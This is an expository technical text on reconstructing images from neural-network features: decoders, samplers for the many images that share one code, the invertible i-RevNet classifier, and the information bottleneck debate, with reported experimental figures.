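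A similar test on HOG had the opposite outcome. The decoder reproduced overall brightness well, although HOG's rescaling removes it. The rescaling includes a small constant that might let a trace of brightness through, so Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the input image by 10 and by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed. The decoder had therefore inferred the brightness from the pattern of edges and from what such scenes usually look like, so it would make a photograph taken in unusually dim light too bright.

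Decoding codes that belong to no image shows the decoder's prior on its own. Dosovitskiy and Brox drew each feature value independently at random from the range it takes in real images. The images decoded from CONV5 looked like abstract art, but those from the fully connected layers looked somewhat like real scenes. A natural-looking reconstruction from the deep layers is therefore not evidence of accuracy, because the decoder can produce one from a meaningless code.

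Dosovitskiy and Brox also estimated how much of the lost detail is due to the training objective. They trained autoencoders with the same architecture, adjusting AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's so that the combined network reproduced its input. The reconstructions from CONV5 were then almost perfect, and those from the fully connected layers were blurred, but far less than with the original AlexNet. The layers are the same size in both cases, so the difference reflects what AlexNet discards, or stores in a form that is hard to decode, because it was trained to classify images.

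The autoencoders also showed a weakness of error curves, which measure the code and the decoder together, so small differences between layers may come from either. The autoencoders' error was lower at the fourth convolutional layer than at the first. No layer can contain more information than the one it is computed from, so extra information can't explain the improvement. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the deeper chain learns a better prior.

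### Perceptual and adversarial losses

Squared pixel error also penalises harmless differences. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's example of black and white zebra stripes, a reconstruction with the stripes shifted by one stripe width is wrong by the full range of pixel values at every pixel. A plain grey picture is wrong by only half the range, so it has a lower squared error even though it has no stripes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) later found that distances between deep features match human judgments of similarity much better than pixel measures do.

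In their 2016 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the decoder G on a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ₁ ‖C(G(φ)) − C(x)‖² − λ₂ log D(G(φ)) + λ₃ ‖G(φ) − x‖²

Here φ is the code and x is the original image. The first term is a perceptual loss, which compares the features of the reconstruction and the original computed by a network C, for which they mainly used AlexNet up to CONV5. The second term is an adversarial loss. A discriminator network D is trained to distinguish reconstructions from photographs, and the loss is low when D gives the reconstruction a high probability of being real. The third term is the earlier squared pixel error.

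They removed the terms one at a time when inverting FC6. With the pixel term alone, the pictures were blurred. Adding the adversarial term made them sharp, but they no longer showed the objects in the original, because any natural-looking picture that roughly fits the blur satisfies both terms. Without the adversarial term, the pictures were noisy. Leaving out only the pixel term did less harm, although training became less stable and artefacts appeared at the borders.

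At FC6 the decoder trained on pixel error alone had an image-space error of 46% and a feature-space error of 79%. AlexNet's code for the blurred picture was therefore almost as far from the target as another photograph's code would be. As in the two-pixel example with the product as code, the expected pre-image was not itself a pre-image. The full loss gave errors of 55% and 48%, somewhat worse in pixels and much better in features. Some of the gain in features might be expected, since C was part of the network under study. But replacing C with a network of the same design trained on unlabelled video gave errors of 51% and 57%, so most of that gain remained.

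They also fed reconstructions back into AlexNet and decoded them again, up to 20 times. The pictures changed little after several rounds when the decoder was trained with the full loss, but quickly drifted from the original when it was trained with pixel error alone.

The sharper pictures are harder to interpret. With a squared-error loss, blur shows where the code leaves the image undetermined. An adversarial loss replaces the blur with specific detail, and the picture doesn't show which details are invented. The decoder also returns only one picture per code. Dosovitskiy and Brox note that feeding it random noise would not produce several, because the training data contain only one image for each code and the loss does not reward variety. Later work changed the encoder instead. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) reports that a decoder for an adversarially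 trained AlexNet produced less distorted edges with 37% as many trainable parameters.

### Decoders for current encoders

Most current encoders are vision transformers. They cut an image into square patches and compute a vector, called a token, for each patch. The tokens exchange information at every layer. In a common design with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each token has 768 numbers, as many as the patch has colour values (16 × 16 × 3). The whole code is then as large as the image, so the counting argument that rules out an exact inverse for AlexNet's class scores does not apply.

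Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, use decoders to compare such encoders. Their decoder has four transformer blocks followed by upsampling layers. They keep the encoder frozen and train the decoder to minimize squared pixel error on 115,000 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. Before decoding, they scale every token to length one, which removes outliers but also discards any information in the token's length.

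Their main comparison is between SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that is trained only to match pictures with captions, and its successor SigLIP2, whose training also includes writing captions and predicting hidden parts of the image. They tested both at four resolutions, from 224 to 512 pixels a side. They scored each reconstruction by embedding it and the original with a separate model, either CLIP or a large SigLIP2, and measuring the angle between the two embeddings. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at every resolution with both scoring models. The largest p-value in the sixteen significance tests was 0.00022.

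Such p-values show that the difference is consistent but don't measure its size. Training objectives are a plausible explanation, but the training data also differed, since SigLIP learned only from English captions and SigLIP2 from many languages. The score also depends on what the judging model can detect, and it might hardly change if an object were displaced. Allakhverdov and colleagues then ranked other encoders and found that those trained on image-based tasks did better, as did those with higher input resolution. The two factors overlap in that ranking, because all five models in the CLIP group, four of them trained only to match pictures with captions, worked at 224 pixels, while DINOv2 worked at 518 and the segmentation model SAM at 1,024. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) reports a similar contrast using an image generator instead of a plain decoder. Pictures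 generated from DINOv2 features were closer in content to the originals than those from CLIP features, especially when the generator received few tokens.

The more informative experiments of Allakhverdov and colleagues edit the code. They used 1,024 photographs, and copies with red and blue swapped, to compute a single matrix that turns a photograph's tokens into those of its copy. They required the matrix to preserve lengths and angles and, like the colour swap, to restore the original when applied twice. On new photographs, decoding the edited tokens gave nearly the same picture as swapping the colours first and then encoding and decoding the result. The decoder had never been trained on such swaps, and a prior for natural colours would have worked against them. This is the apple experiment on a larger scale, and it also indicates that the encoder stores colour in a form that one linear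 operation, the same at every position, can change.

Another matrix, fitted to turn the tokens of greyscale pictures into those of colour pictures, worked reliably for skin, trees, grass and sky, which have predictable colours. The matrix adds these colours using the encoder's information about what the objects are, before the decoder receives anything, so invented colour does not always come from the decoder alone.

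Other researchers now use decoders to check how much information a processing step loses. In *VFMF*, a study of video prediction, Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2025), including Vedaldi, compressed DINOv2 features from 3,072 numbers per position to 16, then expanded and decoded them. Principal component analysis, a standard linear compression, led to blurry pictures, while a learned compression of the same size preserved far more detail. The score for labelling street scenes pixel by pixel also fell further with the linear method, from 68.4 to 54.7, than with the learned one, which scored 65.6. *DINO-Tok* (2025) addresses a loss inside the encoder itself. According to the paper, the final features of a frozen DINO model suppress fine texture, so the decoder also receives features from a shallow layer.

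In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) study registers, which decoders usually ignore. These are four extra tokens in recent DINO models that belong to no patch. They trained decoders with and without the registers, combining pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses, and report PSNR and FID. PSNR expresses pixel error on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better. FID compares the overall statistics of reconstructions and photographs, and lower is better. FID does not compare each reconstruction with its own original, so a decoder that invented convincing scenes could still score well.

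With registers, PSNR rose from 19.49 to 19.73 decibels for DINOv2 and from 20.30 to 20.54 for DINOv3. FID fell from 0.521 to 0.472 for DINOv2 and from 0.467 to 0.442 for DINOv3. A PSNR of 20 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of a tenth of the full range, so these pictures are still some way from exact copies, even though their overall statistics are nearly indistinguishable from those of photographs.

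To find out what the registers contribute, Drexlin and colleagues kept a trained decoder and the patch tokens fixed and replaced only the registers. With registers from a recoloured copy of the image, the reconstruction's average colour moved towards the copy's by about half the change that the recolouring had made. With registers from a different scene, the reconstruction's brightness moved towards that scene's in 19 of 20 cases. On DISTS, a measure of differences in structure and texture, the error was 0.104 with the image's own registers, 0.129 with average registers, and 0.133 with registers that a separate network had predicted for other images.

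That network predicts an image's registers from its patch tokens, so its predictions cannot contain any information about the image that the patches lack. When the decoder used the registers predicted for the image being reconstructed, the DISTS error was 0.112, much closer to the result with the true registers than to the result with average ones. Drexlin and colleagues then tested the patch-only decoder and the decoder with registers on the output of an image generator that produces patch tokens but no registers. Adding predicted registers lowered the FID from 1.82 to 1.64, although both decoders received the same patches. The patch-only decoder had evidently not made full use of its input, so detail missing from a reconstruction may still be in the code.

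## Sampling the many images that share one code

A blurred reconstruction shows that a code leaves part of the image undetermined, but often not which part. In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018) trained a classifier on handwritten digits with random positions, angles and sizes. The classifier used global pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature over the whole image. A decoder trained on squared pixel error produced very blurry digits from the next layer's code. The blur could have come from uncertainty about a digit's position, slant or handwriting style. They then drew several images from the distribution of images given the code. The digits kept their style and slant but appeared in different places, so the code had lost only the position.

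A single sharp reconstruction would not have settled the question either, because it would have shown the digit in one place without indicating that the place was arbitrary. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) interpret what stays constant across samples as information in the code, and what varies as information the model has discarded.

The rule has two kinds of exception. A property can stay constant across samples because it hardly varies in natural images, like the difference of 6 in the two-pixel example. To test whether the code supplies it, one has to change the code and check whether the property changes in the samples, as in the experiment with the recoloured apple. A property can also vary because the sampler failed to use information in the code.

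### One pixel at a time

Nash and colleagues used PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model. It draws the pixel values in order, from left to right and top to bottom, and each value depends on the code h and the values already drawn:

p(x | h) = p(x₁ | h) · p(x₂ | x₁, h) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, h) · …

If the code is the sum of two pixels and equals 10, an ideal model picks 2 or 8 for the left pixel with equal probability. The right pixel must then be 10 minus the left one, so the model never returns the average, (5,5).

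Training minimises −log p(x | h), averaged over images and their codes. This loss would reduce to the ordinary decoder's squared error if p were a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. A more flexible model can divide its probability among several distinct images.

The loss also gives an estimate of how much information the code contains. It can't fall below H(x | h), the uncertainty about the image that remains once the code is known, and it exceeds this minimum to the extent that the model's distribution is wrong. The information I that the code carries about the image therefore has a lower bound:

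I(x; h) = H(x) − H(x | h) ≥ H(x) − loss

In the two-pixel example the lowest possible loss is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Nash and colleagues inverted four layers of small classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and tiny photographs. Samples from the first convolutional layer were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Samples from the second convolutional layer kept positions, styles and colours but differed in fine detail. Samples from the fully connected layer varied much more, especially for photographs, but kept colour and object structure. The class scores for handwritten digits still preserved slant and style.

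The estimated information fell most between the two convolutional layers, where the samples hardly look different. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains. The visible variety of samples is therefore a poor guide to the number of bits lost.

For the digits in random positions, global pooling reduced the estimate by about 4.5 nats, the information in a choice among about 90 equally likely alternatives. This figure is a difference between two lower bounds, so it is not itself a bound. The network with pooling was slightly more accurate than the one without, at 98.9% against 98.7%. But a third network, which had no convolutions, retained the least information by this measure and was also the least accurate, at 95.0%, so discarding information evidently does not by itself improve accuracy.

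They also tracked the estimate during training on ordinary handwritten digits. It rose and then fell, as the information bottleneck theory predicts. It was considerably higher for a network they had deliberately overfitted. Saxe and colleagues had earlier found no such compression in networks with rectifiers. The result supports the theory but does not settle the dispute, because the estimate is a bound, which can also fall if later codes are harder for PixelCNN++ to decode.

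### A separate variable for what the code leaves out

Rombach and colleagues avoid modelling pixels directly. They first train an autoencoder, whose encoder E compresses an image to 128 numbers in most of their experiments and whose decoder D turns them back into a picture. An invertible network t then converts these numbers into an equally long list v, with the classifier's code z as a side input. It consists mainly of coupling layers, which can be undone exactly. Apart from a constant, its training loss is

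½ ‖t(E(x) | z)‖² − log |det ∇t(E(x) | z)|

The first term pulls v towards zero. The second rewards t for stretching the space, which stops t from mapping every image to the same point. Together they push v towards a standard normal distribution for every code, so v contains only what the code leaves out. To sample an image, one draws a random v, runs t backwards with the code z and decodes the result with D.

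On AlexNet, the samples' FID rose only from 23.6 at the last convolutional layer to 27.4 at the class probabilities, so the samples look natural at every depth. Rombach and colleagues also rebuilt a decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox's kind with a similar architecture, and its FID rose from 25.2 to 352.6 over the same layers. FID doesn't measure whether AlexNet would map the samples back to the original code.

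In FaceNet, a face recognition network, the variance among samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in deeper layers, which is desirable in a system that has to recognise people from any angle, but glasses stayed in place at every layer. To test whether FaceNet uses this information, Rombach and colleagues trained another invertible network to separate the autoencoder's numbers into factors such as hair colour, glasses, gender and age. They swapped in one factor at a time from another photograph and passed the edited picture through FaceNet. Its output was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. FaceNet compares faces by the distance between its outputs, so it may fail to recognise someone who has put on glasses.

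Another experiment gives some evidence that classifiers discard information they do not need. Rombach and colleagues trained SqueezeNet, a small classifier, on digits with random colours. After 4,000 training steps, a late layer's code explained 38.4% of the variance in background colour and 2.6% of the variance in digit class. After 36,000 steps, the figures were 2.8% and 36.1%. The network could have kept the colour and separated the digits only in its last layer, but it did not. The task is very simple, though, and the colours carry no information about the class.

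They also sampled images from the codes that a ResNet-50 classifier produced for patches of pure texture. The samples showed complete, recognisable objects of the matching class, which supports the earlier hypothesis that such classifiers rely on texture. The image generator had learned to produce whole objects, so the shapes in these samples are not evidence that the codes contained shape information.

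### Diffusion from self-supervised features

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) added random noise to photographs and trained a diffusion model to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the original photograph's code. The loss is the distance between the predicted and the actual noise. Sampling starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the code, so different starting noise leads to different images.

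They applied it to self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels by giving similar codes to altered copies of the same picture, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one. The training objective applies to the output of a small additional network, the projector, which people usually discard after training. The code they later use is instead the 2,048-number output of the main network, or backbone.

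Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph in these ways, encoded each version and sampled from the codes. Samples from the backbone reflected changes in the object's size, the background colours and the switch to greyscale, but not vertical shifts. Samples from the projector no longer reflected the greyscale or background changes. Most of the invariance therefore seems to arise in the projector, which users discard. This fits the team's finding that simple classifiers were about ten percentage points more accurate when trained on backbone codes than on projector codes. According to Bordes and colleagues, many researchers had believed that the backbone's code was invariant to these alterations.

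The evidence for each alteration is a small set of pictures, not a measured rate.

### Checking samples against the code

A sample reveals an invariance only if the encoder gives it nearly the same code as the original image. The basic check is therefore to re-encode each sample and measure the distance between its code and the original's. Without this check, a generator that ignores the code and draws any natural image would make the encoder seem invariant to everything.

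Nash and colleagues compared this distance with that of the nearest training image, using 500 test images from each dataset. On the tiny photographs, samples from the second convolutional layer averaged 0.064, against 0.096 for the nearest training image. At the fully connected layer, the training image was closer, at 0.528 against 0.739 for a random sample. Even the best of ten samples was slightly farther away than the training image, at 0.579. Some of the variety among samples at that layer must therefore be sampling error, so the variety overstates what the classifier ignores.

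Bordes and colleagues re-encoded their samples and ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by how close their codes were to each sample's code. If the sampler follows the code, the original image should come first. Its mean rank was 1.00 for DINO and 1.16 for SimCLR, both self-supervised encoders, and 5.65 for a network trained with labels. A sampler that ignored the code would give a mean rank of about 25,000. Bordes and colleagues point out that training with labels gives many images of a class similar codes, so a small error is enough to change the nearest neighbour. The supervised network's higher mean rank therefore does not necessarily mean larger errors.

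Re-encoding cannot detect a sampler that covers only part of the pre-image set. In the two-pixel example, a sampler that always returned (2,8) would match the code perfectly and make it look as if the code recorded which side is brighter. Computing the likelihood of new images would reveal the problem, because the sampler gives (8,2) zero probability, which makes its loss infinite. Nash and colleagues found visibly less variety in samples from a stacked generative adversarial network, an earlier system whose designers had to add a term that rewards variety. They could adjust the weight of that term, so the amount of variety partly reflects their choice. In Rombach and colleagues' method, the likelihood covers only the autoencoder's numbers, so it does not measure variation in details that the autoencoder drops.

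Bordes and colleagues also found that a sampler can fail to reconstruct information that the code contains. They encoded segmentation maps of street scenes, in which flat colours mark roads, cars and people. A sampler trained on ImageNet photographs reconstructed the maps poorly, but one trained on such maps reproduced them almost exactly from the same encoder's codes. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applies the diffusion method to a later encoder and states without qualification that qualities that vary across samples are not in the representation. The street-scene result shows that this holds only if the sampler is good enough. Shu makes a similar objection to learned decoders in general, because their output depends on their own architecture and training data as well as on the code.

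### Samplers for newer encoders

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) add a trainable copy of some of the blocks in a large text-to-image diffusion model, leaving the original weights unchanged. The copy receives the classifier's features and adjusts the original blocks' output. The features come from the last layer before pooling, where a ResNet-50 still has 2,048 numbers at each position in a 7 × 7 grid. For comparison, they also trained versions on the pooled features, which average over the positions, and they re-encoded 10,000 samples for each version.

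| Classifier | Similarity to the target features, full / pooled | Same top class as the original, full / pooled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 / 0.09 | 63% / 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 / 0.18 | 76% / 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 / 0.14 | 81% / 23% |

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the features, so 1 means they point in the same direction. With pooled features, the code only partly guides the sampler, which produced natural pictures only under a much stronger influence from a fixed text prompt for a high-quality, detailed and professional image. Neukirch and colleagues call these samples unreliable for studying a model's structure and argue that pooled features are too coarse. But Bordes and colleagues' samples also came from pooled features and stayed close to their targets, so the sampler probably caused much of the failure.

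Checking whether samples get the expected class is a weak substitute for comparing their features. ResNet-50 assigned the expected class to 77% of the samples made from SwinV2's features but only 63% of those made from its own, probably just because the SwinV2 samples showed the right object more clearly.

In *Generation as Reverse Encoding*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) sample in two stages with DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder. Their system, RevFlow, generates last-layer features from a class label, then early-layer features from those, and finally decodes the early features to pixels. In one of their examples, a decoder that returns a single answer turned a grey hat red. Decoding early features computed from real images gave a PSNR of 30.25 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 3% of the range, while decoding last-layer features of real images gave 19.87 decibels, or about 10%.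 The higher figure measures reconstruction from early features that already contain the detail, so it does not apply to pictures sampled from deep features.

Shi and colleagues designed RevFlow to generate images, and one of their training choices could be a drawback for studying invariances. They add noise to the deep features that guide the second stage so that it tolerates imperfect input. This improved FID from 2.10 to 1.96, but it could also make the sampler insensitive to small differences between codes, and colour may depend on those differences.

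### Pre-images outside the samples

All these samplers are trained on ordinary images and are designed to return images of the same kind. Rombach and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial images from the pre-images they want to recover.

The restriction matters for security. Given the code of a guide image from Sabour and colleagues' attack, a good sampler would practically never return the feature adversary, even though the two images have nearly the same code. Even if a thousand samples all show dogs, an altered picture of something else could still have the same code.

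Samplers can still show how a known attack has changed an image's code. Bordes and colleagues altered a picture of a dog with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Samples from the supervised network's code then showed a lion. Samples from the self-supervised encoders' codes still showed dogs until the alteration became visible. This attack takes only a single step, so the result is weak evidence about resistance to stronger attacks.

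Rombach and colleagues ran a similar test on a ResNet-101 classifier that mistook an altered picture of a Siamese cat for a mountain lion. They combined the altered picture's code with the v of the original, so that only the effect of the attack would show. (Invertible classifiers allow an exact version of this swap.) The decoded picture looked more like a mountain lion with each deeper layer, and it changed more at layers that discarded more information. They conclude that invariance makes a network vulnerable. However, an attack's effect can also build up from layer to layer for other reasons, and comparing layers within one network cannot separate the two explanations.

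## i-RevNet: a classifier that can be run backwards exactly

When a reconstruction is poor, the network may have discarded information about the image, or the inversion method may have failed to recover it. Jacobsen and colleagues removed this ambiguity with i-RevNet, a classifier in which every stage before the last has a known inverse. Anyone with the network's weights and the features entering its last stage can calculate the original image without a search, a trained decoder or a natural-image prior.

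### Coupling layers

Most steps in an ordinary network have no inverse. A rectifier turns both −1 and −5 into 0. In residual networks (ResNets), the standard image classifiers of the late 2010s, each block outputs x + F(x), where x is the block's input and F is a small network. Adding x passes more of the input on but does not guarantee an inverse. If F(x) = x², for example, the inputs 2 and −3 both give 6.

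Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, avoid the problem with a coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, leaves the first unchanged and adds a function of the first to the second:

y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁)

The output still contains x₁, so one can recover x₂ by computing m(x₁) again and subtracting it from y₂. Since m never has to be inverted, it can be any function, including a deep network with rectifiers. Inverting the layer takes no more computation than applying it. A single coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the two halves. Dinh and colleagues note that at least three layers are needed before every input number can influence every output number, and they generally used four.

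NICE generates images rather than classifying them. It learns to turn images into codes with a simple, known distribution, so drawing a new code and running the layers backwards produces a new image. Additive coupling layers also preserve volume, which makes the probability of an image easy to calculate. If such a layer shrinks small differences in some directions, it must stretch them in others.

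### RevNet

Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, used coupling layers in a classifier to save memory. Back-propagation needs the output of every layer, and training software normally stores all these outputs until the backward calculation reaches them. The memory required therefore grows with the network's depth. In a RevNet, each block computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)
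y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

and the software recovers its input when needed, first x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂). It can therefore discard most layers' outputs during the forward calculation. Recomputing them takes about a third more operations in theory and, by Gomez and colleagues' estimate, closer to half more in practice. In return, one of their implementations fitted 128 images at a time on each graphics processor, compared with 32 for the original ResNet.

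Gomez and colleagues were surprised at how little making a ResNet reversible reduced its accuracy. On ImageNet, a 104-layer RevNet had an error rate of 23.10%, compared with 23.01% for a 101-layer ResNet with about as many parameters. On two collections of tiny photographs, no RevNet was more than half a percentage point worse than its ResNet counterpart.

However, a RevNet is not fully reversible. Like a ResNet, it has a few layers that reduce the image's resolution by pooling or skipping positions. These layers discard numbers, so the software has to store their inputs. This hardly affects memory use because there are so few of these layers, but they might discard all the information that the classifier needs to discard. RevNets therefore don't show whether a classifier can work without discarding information.

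### How i-RevNet works

Jacobsen and colleagues replaced the remaining lossy layers with a reshuffling of pixels, which stacks the four values in each two-by-two block as four channels at a single position. Unlike max pooling, this keeps all four values. It quadruples the number of channels and halves the width and height of the grid, so later filters cover a larger part of the picture, as they would after pooling.

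Each step of i-RevNet takes two halves, u and v, and produces two new ones:

u′ = S(v)
v′ = u + F(v)

S is the reshuffling, or does nothing in the many steps that keep the resolution unchanged. F consists of three convolutions, each preceded by a normalisation and a rectifier. (In steps that reshuffle, u has to be rearranged too, so that the two terms of the sum have the same shape. The published equation omits this.) The inverse is

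v = S⁻¹(u′)
u = v′ − F(v)

Suppose that u and v are single numbers, F(t) = t² and S does nothing. Starting from (3, −2), the first step moves −2 to the front and computes 3 + (−2)² = 7, which gives (−2, 7). The second step gives (7, −2 + 7²) = (7, 47). In this result, 7 is the earlier v, so subtracting its square from 47 recovers the earlier u, −2, and restores (−2, 7). Subtracting (−2)² from 7 then restores (3, −2). F has no inverse, since 4 could be the square of 2 or of −2, but the steps can still be reversed because each one keeps the number it squares. Without reshuffling, two i-RevNet steps are the same as one RevNet block.

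Jacobsen and colleagues built two versions. The bijective version has 300 layers in 100 blocks. It first reshuffles the 224 by 224 colour image, and every layer up to the final stage has 150,528 numbers, as many as the image. The resolution falls to 7 by 7, with 3,072 channels at each position. The injective version has 56 layers and adds channels of zeros at the start, so its layers have about twice as many numbers as the image. Different images still have different codes, but most possible codes do not correspond to any image.

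Both versions lose information at the end, where the network averages each channel over all positions, applies a rectifier and computes 1,000 class scores. In the bijective version, these steps reduce 150,528 numbers to 3,072 and then to 1,000.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

Jacobsen and colleagues compared both versions with a ResNet and a RevNet. Top-1 error is the share of validation images whose highest-scoring class is wrong.

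| Network | Invertible up to the final stage | Top-1 error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | no | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, injective | yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, bijective | yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

These results date from 2018, and all four networks are weak by current standards, but comparing them is still informative. The injective i-RevNet matches the ResNet's accuracy but has about seven times as many parameters, mostly because its layers are wider. The bijective i-RevNet is about the same size as the ResNet, but its error rate is two percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues did not search widely for good settings and expected that further engineering could narrow the gap between their two versions. The bijective network's training loss fell at nearly the same rate as the ResNet's, so invertibility did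 not seem to make learning harder. Training took about a third longer than for a plain RevNet.

### What changes from layer to layer

All layers of the bijective network contain the same information up to the final stage, so later layers can only change how it is represented. To measure this change, Jacobsen and colleagues used about 120,000 training images from 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They averaged the features from every block over all positions and trained two simple classifiers on the averages. One was a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries. The other gave each image the class of its nearest neighbour in feature space.

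Both classifiers became more accurate with depth, as they did on a ResNet's features. Accuracy rose most sharply in the last three layers. On i-RevNet's final features, the linear classifier slightly exceeded the 77% accuracy of the network itself, which had been trained on all 1,000 classes and not adapted to these 100. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the network gradually separates the classes and brings images of the same class closer together.

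The averaging complicates this result. It leaves only a few dozen numbers per image in the early blocks, which have few channels, but 3,072 at the end. The simple classifiers therefore receive many more numbers from the deep layers, even though the full codes are equally informative. Some of the classifiers' improvement must come from the network moving information out of positions, which the averaging destroys, into channels, which it keeps.

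The contraction also cannot apply to the whole feature space. The bijective i-RevNet consists entirely of additive coupling and rearrangement, so it preserves volume just as NICE does without its final scaling step. If it pulls images of the same class together in some directions, it has to push images apart in others. (The singular values, which measure this stretching and shrinking, determine how sensitive the inverse is to small errors in the code.)

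Jacobsen and colleagues next asked how many directions in the final feature space the classes occupy. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using the labels, and kept only the first d components of the averaged features. The accuracy of both simple classifiers fell significantly only when d was about 200 or less. Since the analysis kept the directions needed to separate the classes without using the labels, class differences must be among the largest differences in the averaged features. The small number of directions is not remarkable in itself, because a linear classifier for 100 classes never needs more than 99. The result also shows little about the full code, because the averaging had already removed most of its numbers.

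Because the bijective network has an exact inverse, every possible code is the code of exactly one image, provided that pixel values may leave their normal range. Jacobsen and colleagues moved in a straight line from the code of one picture to the code of another and inverted points along the way. The images were noisy but mostly recognisable, and they were not simple overlays of the two originals. For some pairs of faces, the straight line seemed to correspond to a rotation of the head. Dosovitskiy and Brox had obtained much smoother transitions from mixtures of AlexNet codes, but with a decoder trained to produce plausible pictures. The exact inverse has no such training, so the noise comes from the code itself. The published sequences are a few selected examples with hand-adjusted steps, so they don't show how often a straight line has a meaningful interpretation.

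### What i-RevNet proves

The argument against the common belief about discarding information has two premises. The first is that i-RevNet loses no information before the final averaging. This follows from the network's equations, whatever it has learned. In practice, the reconstructions were exact apart from rounding errors of a few millionths of the image's length. In the terms used so far, everything in the image is *present* in the code.

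The second premise is that i-RevNet classifies about as well as comparable networks that do discard information. The evidence for this is somewhat weaker, because the version that matches their accuracy is much larger, and the one of equal size is less accurate. The experiments therefore do not show that a network can keep all the information without being larger or less accurate. They still refute the belief that a network must progressively discard information to classify well, because one good classifier that doesn't is a sufficient counterexample. Even the bijective version is far more accurate than AlexNet, whose blurred reconstructions helped to support that belief.

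The bijective i-RevNet is less accurate than the injective one, but it is better evidence that a network can classify images without discarding information. The injective version has enough spare room to carry something like an untouched copy of the image next to an ordinary classifier, which would be a trivial way to keep everything. The bijective version has no room for this because its layers are no larger than the image.

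The conclusion concerns where a network loses information. Any classifier that outputs only a class label must discard most of the image at some point, and i-RevNet does so in its last few operations. (A later, fully invertible RevNet removes even this loss by keeping the remaining numbers as nuisance variables.)

i-RevNet shows only that a classifier can avoid losing information about the image. Ordinary networks can still lose some. AlexNet's last layers, for example, are too small to keep everything.

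i-RevNet does not necessarily use all the information it keeps. It averages each channel of its last features before computing the 1,000 class scores, so any change to those features that preserves the averages has no effect on the scores. Some changes to the averages can also leave the scores the same. By the counting argument used for AlexNet, a vast number of images must share any given set of scores. An i-RevNet with random weights would be just as invertible as a trained one, so a perfect reconstruction from a trained network's features reveals nothing about what the network has learned. A blurred reconstruction from AlexNet is more informative, because it reflects which details training has made easy or hard to recover.

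### The dispute over the information bottleneck

Jacobsen and colleagues also present i-RevNet as evidence against a requirement of the information bottleneck theory. The theory describes a layer T by two quantities. I(X;T) is the mutual information between the input X and the layer, which Nash and colleagues estimated for their classifiers. I(T;Y) is the corresponding quantity for the correct class Y. The best representation minimises

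I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how much information about the class is worth relative to compression of the input.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked how much information each layer of a tiny network held about the input and about the class during training. The input was one of 4,096 patterns of twelve binary digits, each belonging to one of two classes, and up to seven hidden layers narrowed from twelve units to two. Each unit applied the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. To estimate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. The layers gained information about the class in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression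 is largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting, and they expected larger networks to behave the same way.

In i-RevNet, I(X;T) cannot fall at any layer before the final stage. The network still classifies new images well, so Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that good classification does not require this kind of compression.

That conclusion holds for the exact value of I(X;T), but this value hardly distinguishes i-RevNet from the networks that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that a tanh network without internal noise gives each of the 4,096 inputs a different output at every layer, except for a negligible set of weights. Even a layer of two units can keep the inputs distinct, because its outputs can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. I(X;T) is therefore the logarithm of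 4,096, about 8.3 nats, at every layer and throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. It cannot fall in either case. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with narrower bins, the estimates approached 8.3 and the apparent compression disappeared.

The 30 bins are each about 0.067 wide, so outputs of 0.90 and 0.91 fall into the same one. The estimate treats them as identical, although the next layer receives two different numbers. The last hidden layer has two units with 30 bins each, which gives 900 possible combinations, so the estimate can distinguish at most 900 of the 4,096 inputs. Such an estimate falls when the outputs for different inputs move close together, and Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments had measured this clustering.

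To make information about the input a quantity that can change, they added a little random noise to every hidden unit during training and use. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, a handwritten-digit classifier averaged 50 errors, the same as without noise. In noisy networks, information about the input sometimes fell during training. Whether or not it fell, its changes tracked how closely inputs of the same class clustered together.

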